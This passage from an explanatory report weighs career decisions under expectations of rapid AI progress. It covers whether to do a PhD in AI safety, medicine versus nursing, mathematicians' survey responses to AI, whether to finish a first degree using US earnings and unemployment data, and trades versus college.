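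- If there is a 50% chance of AGI in the next ten years and the yearly risk never changes, the research has to be only 1.4 times as good, because in many cases AGI takes much longer than ten years.

A threefold improvement is enough in the first and third cases but not in the second.

It is less clear that a PhD makes anyone's research three times better. One commenter wrote that many PhDs teach bad methods and obscure writing, and sometimes reward fraud. Gleave and colleagues had warned that mentorship varies a lot between advisers, and Gleave agreed that applicants should question an adviser's students before accepting an offer. He still thought even a mediocre PhD drills in habits he often finds missing in AI safety research, such as comparing results with a baseline, repeating runs and reporting confidence intervals. But he acknowledged that people with PhDs may succeed partly because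 universities choose applicants who were likely to do well anyway. Another commenter, who has a PhD in cognitive psychology, estimated that students usually spend less than 1% of their working time developing and evaluating research programmes.

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also bases its argument on feedback but reaches the opposite conclusion. Its writer started a PhD in technical AI safety in Germany and quit. In the writer's experience, students may get one meeting a week with a supervisor who isn't an expert on their topic, and they find out whether a project succeeded long after it ends. People in a company check in with colleagues more often, hear which safety problems are urgent, and can implement solutions themselves. The writer thinks most academic papers have no effect on the world.

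Academics also lack computing power and inside access to the most advanced models. The writer called this a medium-sized problem. A student can show that an idea works on a small model, but then somebody with a larger budget has to like it enough to try it at scale. These limits matter less for interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), benchmarks and theory. Still, the writer regularly dropped ideas for lack of computing power.

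The same post gives good reasons to do a PhD. A PhD lets a student build research taste by having ideas and seeing them fail. Professors need one, and it adds credibility in AI governance. It is also often easier to get into a decent PhD programme than to get a job at an AI safety organisation. A safety-minded student may add more to the field by taking the PhD place than by taking the job, because the organisation would otherwise hire someone else who cares about safety, while the university might give the place to someone with no interest in the subject.

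One commenter argued, as a "counterbalance", that anyone who wants to do research and can get a PhD place should take it, because it is the easiest research funding to get without a doctorate. The commenter, who also advertised a doctoral centre at Lancaster University, thought that students can fix many of the other problems by choosing their topic well and attending fellowships and training on the side. Both sides recommended that prospective students work for a while first, to find out whether they want to do research or just like the familiarity of university life.

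The two essays differ less than their titles suggest. Gleave says a job at a top safety nonprofit probably beats a PhD at a low-ranked programme where nobody works on safety, and his opponent says learning ultimately depends on a great mentor. Neither essay compares people who did PhDs with equally able people who took jobs, so the size of the training benefit is still a guess. Part of that benefit may also be shrinking, because the TasteVal results suggest that AI can now outdo experts at designing experiments efficiently. The case for a PhD is strongest when the student will learn to choose problems rather than mostly carry out a supervisor's project.

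Money came up only briefly. A commenter on Lawsen's post had decided against a PhD a few years earlier, largely because industry paid much better. He was now an independent researcher and found it harder to learn rigour and publish papers. He also worried that he lacked the prestige some of his plans needed.

### Medicine and other long training

Todd's June 2025 article for 80,000 Hours advises caution about long training periods in general and names PhDs and medicine. He has no objection to one or two years of training. He also allows that graduate study could still be worth it for four reasons:

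- true expertise is becoming more valuable
- the student can do useful work along the way
- the student expects AI progress to be slow
- the student lacks other options

These exceptions apply more to a PhD in AI than to a medical degree. Medical students can do little useful work in their early years, and people who can get into medical school usually have other options. Aspiring doctors also can't skip the degree and learn on the job, as machine learning researchers can. In the earlier calculation, four years of study cut the acceptable yearly risk to roughly 9%, and a longer course would cut it further.

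On the other hand, Todd's forecast for healthcare is fairly mild. He expects staff to spend less time on diagnosis, administration and monitoring and more on physical tasks such as giving treatments. He expects wages to stay steady, though perhaps to grow more slowly than before. Doctors control their own certification and have a powerful lobby, which could keep AI out of some of their work. People would also use far more healthcare if it were cheaper, but that may not raise pay where governments set the budget. Todd notes that healthcare salaries in Britain fell in real terms over the previous decade even as demand grew.

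In the 2026 interview he suggested that a nurse with AI might do work that used to require a doctor with ten years' experience. If so, nurses could take on some of doctors' work and recoup the cost of their shorter training sooner. Medicine is probably still a reasonable choice for someone who badly wants to be a doctor, but its safety from automation is a weak reason to choose it over nursing.

On impact, Todd described three scenarios in that interview. In the first, people at the leading AI companies are right, AI can do AI research within a couple of years, and AGI follows between 2028 and 2030. In the second, they have overlooked some bottlenecks, and AI that can do AI research arrives in the early 2030s. In the third, current methods stop yielding gains or become too expensive to scale, and progress levels off for perhaps several decades.

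Todd bases his rule of planning for a date somewhat later than the shortest timelines on how likely each of the three scenarios is, how neglected the work is in each, and how much more useful a person could become by waiting. A person's ability to help rises over time, while the value of each person's work falls as the field becomes less neglected, and Todd says the best year to aim for is where the two curves cross. More precisely, a person should keep preparing as long as their ability grows by a larger percentage each year than the value of the work falls. The rule suits students best because they can improve quickly. Established people improve more slowly and can concentrate on the first scenario.

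A five-year PhD starting in autumn 2027 ends in 2032, too late for the first scenario and possibly for the second. Todd's rule therefore only weakly supports a PhD taken purely as preparation. It more strongly supports one or two years of training, or a PhD in which the student produces useful research from the start.

### What young mathematicians expect

Mathematics PhD students are facing the problem earlier than most. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that language models can now produce a decent mathematical result within an hour, with little or no human help. They expect mathematicians to spend more time understanding, judging and explaining mathematics, and want universities to rely more on talks, oral exams and discussion when they hire. If universities do that, a PhD that produces little besides papers will lose much of its value as a credential.

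*Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of graduate students and postdocs. According to a Chinese news report, DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026), the three MIT graduate students had planned a small questionnaire for their department, to help them write it a letter about AI. The questionnaire spread, and they received 268 anonymous replies from almost 60 institutions in at least five countries.

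Nearly 70% of respondents said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics, and more than three quarters said the speed of AI was reducing their motivation for research. Among those who used AI in their research, over half disliked using it, yet more than 60% paid for it themselves. About 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month on the most expensive ChatGPT subscription. DeepTech attributes this mostly to fear of falling behind in the race to publish.

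The survey is too weak to support the view in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) that the field shows signs of dying. Nobody knows how many people saw the questionnaire, so there is no response rate, and those most upset about AI had the most reason to answer and share it. The 70% figure gives a slight drop in someone's chance of staying in academia the same weight as a large one. Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, and all of them were still in academia when they answered. The survey took place before AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November, so one today might well have gloomier results.

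The survey also can't show whether their PhDs were worth starting. A mathematician who leaves for a well-paid job at an AI company counts as a loss to academic mathematics, but may have benefited greatly from the degree.

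## Should a student finish a first degree?

Leaving an undergraduate degree is riskier than leaving a PhD, because people who abandon a PhD still have a first degree to show employers. In his June 2025 article for 80,000 Hours, Todd says finishing college is still worth it for most people because it makes them much more employable. He thinks the case for leaving is stronger than it used to be, especially at universities that don't let students use AI tools, but he usually cautions against leaving without an offer of paid work.

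He also suggests finishing faster, or using the summers for projects that might lead to such an offer sooner. A student who builds something useful for a company over the summer finds out whether anyone would pay for their work, and can go back to class in the autumn if nobody will.

### What graduates earn

Todd doesn't put a number on the boost to employability, but American pay statistics give a rough idea of it. The weekly figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median weekly earnings of full-time wage and salary workers*. The yearly figures for younger people come from *recent college graduates are doing just fine* (2026), a reply by the think tank Michigan Future to the claim that degrees no longer pay.

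| Highest qualification | Median weekly pay, full-time workers aged 25 and over, 2025 | Median yearly earnings, ages 25–34, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| High school | $966 | $40,270 |
| Some college, no degree | $1,062 | $41,560 |
| Associate degree (usually two years) | $1,135 | $47,150 |
| Bachelor's degree | $1,578 | $70,770, including people with higher degrees |

People who started college but didn't finish earn only slightly more than people who never went, about 3% more among 25- to 34-year-olds. Nearly all the extra pay goes to those who finish, so a student who leaves after two years of a four-year course can't expect half the benefit.

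So far AI has not obviously reduced the earnings premium for a degree. People with at least a bachelor's degree earned 82% more than high school graduates in 2024 and 80% more in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 they earned 76% more, based on median weekly earnings of $1,752 and $993 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings*. The decline may be noise, because one quarter isn't strictly comparable with a yearly average.

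### Are recent graduates worse off than other young people?

The unemployment rate for US graduates aged 22 to 27 fell to 5.2% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest in more than a year, according to Federal Reserve Bank of New York data reported in *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026). The share in jobs that don't usually require a degree rose slightly, to 42.5%. Some of those jobs pay well, and some graduates use them to gain experience before moving on.

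Recent graduates are more likely to be unemployed than the average American worker, but the average worker is much older and more experienced. For a student thinking of leaving, the more useful comparison is between recent graduates and people of the same age without a degree. In the first quarter of 2026, 5.7% of recent graduates were unemployed, against 7.2% of young people without a four-year degree, according to New York Fed data reported in JBizNews' *College Grads Face Unemployment Above National Rate for Fifth Straight Year*.

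That gap of 1.5 percentage points probably understates the advantage of a degree, because the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?*, in Indiana University's InContext, argues that the gap has narrowed mainly because fewer young people without degrees are in the labour force, and less because graduates are struggling. Michigan Future's figures show a wider gap in employment. In 2024, about 90% of 25- to 34-year-olds with a degree worked, compared with 81% of high school graduates and 79% of people with some college.

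Graduate unemployment was 5.6% in March 2026, up from 3.6% in March 2019, according to the New York Fed (2026). *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (2026), published on the bank's Liberty Street Economics blog, attributes 64% of the recent increase to remote work. Managers find it harder to train newcomers at a distance, so firms prefer people who already know the job. The bank's economists also think the timing of the rise fits remote work better than generative AI. If they are right, leaving university early is a poor response, since it makes the student an even less experienced applicant. The payroll studies of jobs exposed to AI are more worrying, but they support changing subject more than leaving.

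### Why the average premium can mislead

Graduates earn $516 a week more than people who started college and didn't finish, but a student who leaves wouldn't necessarily lose that much. Those who finish may have been better prepared, more persistent or from richer families, and would probably have earned more anyway. A student who leaves for a good job at an AI company is also very unlike the typical person who drops out because they run out of money or fail exams.

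The benefit also varies widely between graduates. Liberty Street Economics' *When College Might Not Be Worth It* (2025) estimates the typical return on a degree at 12 to 13% a year, and finds lower returns for students who attend an expensive college, receive little financial aid or take five or six years to finish. For at least a quarter of graduates, the degree doesn't seem to pay off.

Past earnings are an even weaker guide to what a degree will add later. The median graduate in these statistics is well into a career that began before AI could write an essay or a program. A return calculated over a whole working life assumes the premium lasts that long, which people with short timelines doubt.

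An enrolled student can ignore the money already spent and consider only the cost of the remaining years. Suppose each year costs $50,000 in fees and lost pay, and the degree causes half of the $516 weekly gap, or about $13,400 a year. Ignoring interest, a student with one year left recovers the cost within four years of graduating, while a student with three years left needs about eleven. If the degree causes the whole gap, the first student needs about two years and the second just under six. Someone who expects AGI in about seven years therefore has a decent financial case for finishing the last year, but a weak one for staying another three. The case for staying is stronger where tuition is free, as in parts of Europe.

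### Two students who thought about leaving

In *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI development?* (2025), Oliver Kuperman asked the Effective Altruism Forum whether he should leave college or at least give up computer science. He was due to graduate in 2028, and the prediction market Manifold gave a 48% chance of AGI before then. He already felt worse at coding than ChatGPT, and he expected a surplus of computer science graduates to compete for a shrinking number of junior jobs. He wanted to help with AI safety but didn't think he could be a genius researcher, and he couldn't have finished a PhD before 2031.

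One commenter strongly advised almost anyone who wants a high-impact career against dropping out without an excellent alternative. They suspected that degrees may become more valuable as signals, because AI will help weak applicants do well on the trial tasks that employers set. That seems plausible, but AI can do coursework too, so a degree will keep its value as a signal only if universities examine students in ways that AI can't help with.

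Another commenter, David Mathers, warned Kuperman against relying on Metaculus, whose forecasters then expected AGI by about 2030. The Metaculus question required only that a model pass four hard tests, which is far less than doing every part of an office job. Mathers added that models couldn't remember things for long or act coherently over weeks. The point about coherence is much weaker now that models can finish some week-long software tasks. Kuperman replied that he mostly wanted to know what to do in the time before AGI.

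A 19-year-old in the first year of a maths degree in the European Union asked on LessWrong, *Should i drop uni, because of AI?* The student had planned to work in finance or data analysis, but had read *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Both careers now seemed to the student like dead ends, because AGI might do the work better and more cheaply by graduation in 2027. The student was considering getting a quick manual qualification, taking an undemanding job, and spending a few years travelling and partying before a possible collapse of civilisation.

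One respondent who had dropped out because of AI advised against doing the same. They argued that AGI might arrive much later than the scenario suggests, so someone who cares mainly about their own wellbeing should stay prepared for slow progress. Manual work might not be safe either, since AI could guide untrained people through it with augmented-reality goggles. The student could take a break and come back, or switch to another subject, which is easiest in the first year. The respondent didn't regret leaving, but they had left a master's course when they already had a bachelor's degree, and they hadn't left to improve their own life.

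Another reply pointed out that if civilisation is about to collapse, skipping university doesn't gain the student much, so they should base the decision on futures where it matters more. This is a good argument about income, because a degree pays off mainly if AGI comes later. It works less well for people who want to have an impact. They may think their work matters most if AGI comes soon, and in that case a year of required courses is a bigger loss.

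### Drop out to do what?

A Harvard graduate who had spent college expecting AGI to arrive soon wrote on LessWrong about friends who asked whether they should drop out. The graduate would answer, "Drop out to do what?" If a friend already had a full-time job in AI safety lined up, the graduate fully supported leaving. If the friend planned to study independently and look for work, the graduate hesitated, because a student can do both while enrolled and avoid a gap in their CV.

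This is close to Todd's rule about having a paid offer, though the graduate also accepts a place in a serious research programme. An earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly argued that "don't go to school" isn't a plan, so students should compare staying with particular jobs. A commenter disagreed, saying that few students have a specific job to compare with school, and that for many, leaving is the first chance to decide for themselves what to work on. In the commenter's view, limiting students to plans they already have would remove much of the benefit of leaving. That may be true for students who have savings and a habit of finishing projects without deadlines, but most have little evidence that this describes them.

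Visa rules can decide whether a student finishes a degree. The Harvard graduate would probably have left by the third year, but as an international student needed the degree to stay in the United States. The graduate instead designed a major with fewer time-consuming requirements, and estimated that this freed hundreds of hours for AI safety research. The graduate's one regret was not taking more advanced statistics, which later proved useful at work.

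Another student, who was considering leaving after one year, planned to put only about 15% of their effort into classes by the second year if they stayed. Leaving would therefore free up less time than it seems to, but staying would also teach them less. A commenter suggested an easier major that would take about 15 hours a week and still provide a respectable degree as insurance against slow AI progress.

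### The students in the news

In 2025 the press reported on students who left elite universities because of AI, though for quite different reasons. Landymore reports in *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* that Alice Blair, who enrolled at MIT in 2023, feared AGI would kill everyone before she could graduate. She became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and had no plans to return.

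Nikola Jurković, a Harvard alumnus, argued instead that if AI will automate your career by the end of the decade, each year in college takes a year from a short career. He thought AGI was perhaps four years away and full automation five or six. But even on his dates, a student with one year left might roughly recover the cost of finishing, based on the invented figures above. Landymore also mentions that many students were leaving to join AI start-ups. They may not have been acting out of fear, since a good job offer has always been a reason to leave college.

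None of this measures a trend, because journalists look for striking cases, and students who worry about AGI but finish their degrees rarely make the news. The Harvard graduate counted about ten people in Boston who, over three years, had dropped out or taken leave because of AGI. The number was rising, but it is tiny for a city with so many universities, and some of the ten may have gone back.

### College or a trade?

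Todd told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that it makes little sense to advise a college student who could go into consulting to become a plumber, because consultants' pay starts so much higher. He would rather the student look for office work that is harder for AI, such as work involving social skills, messy problems or management.

Pay figures for the second quarter of 2026 show how much the answer depends on the person. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Quartiles and selected deciles of usual weekly earnings by educational attainment* lists median weekly earnings of $994 for high school graduates and $1,768 for people with at least a bachelor's degree. If the lower median rose 5% a year and the higher one fell 5% a year, they would take almost six years to meet.

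But a quarter of high school graduates earn $1,439 or more, while a quarter of people with degrees earn $1,212 or less. At the same rates of change, someone earning $1,439 would catch up with the median graduate in about two years. A trainee may also earn a wage while learning and avoid student debt. The earnings figures cover all jobs, not just trades, but they suggest that a student who would make an excellent electrician and a mediocre accountant has good reason to consider the trade even now.

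Todd agrees that the case for complex physical skills is stronger than it used to be for someone undecided between college and a trade, though he expects robots to catch up eventually. Trades could also suffer well before then if office workers lose their jobs. A commenter who had lived in a country with high unemployment told the maths student that well-paid occupations there filled up very quickly, and that people put off maintaining their homes.

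The maths student had found the course hard and done no internships, so whether to finish was probably a closer call than for Todd's would-be consultant. A year's leave would have let the student try a trade without giving up the university place.
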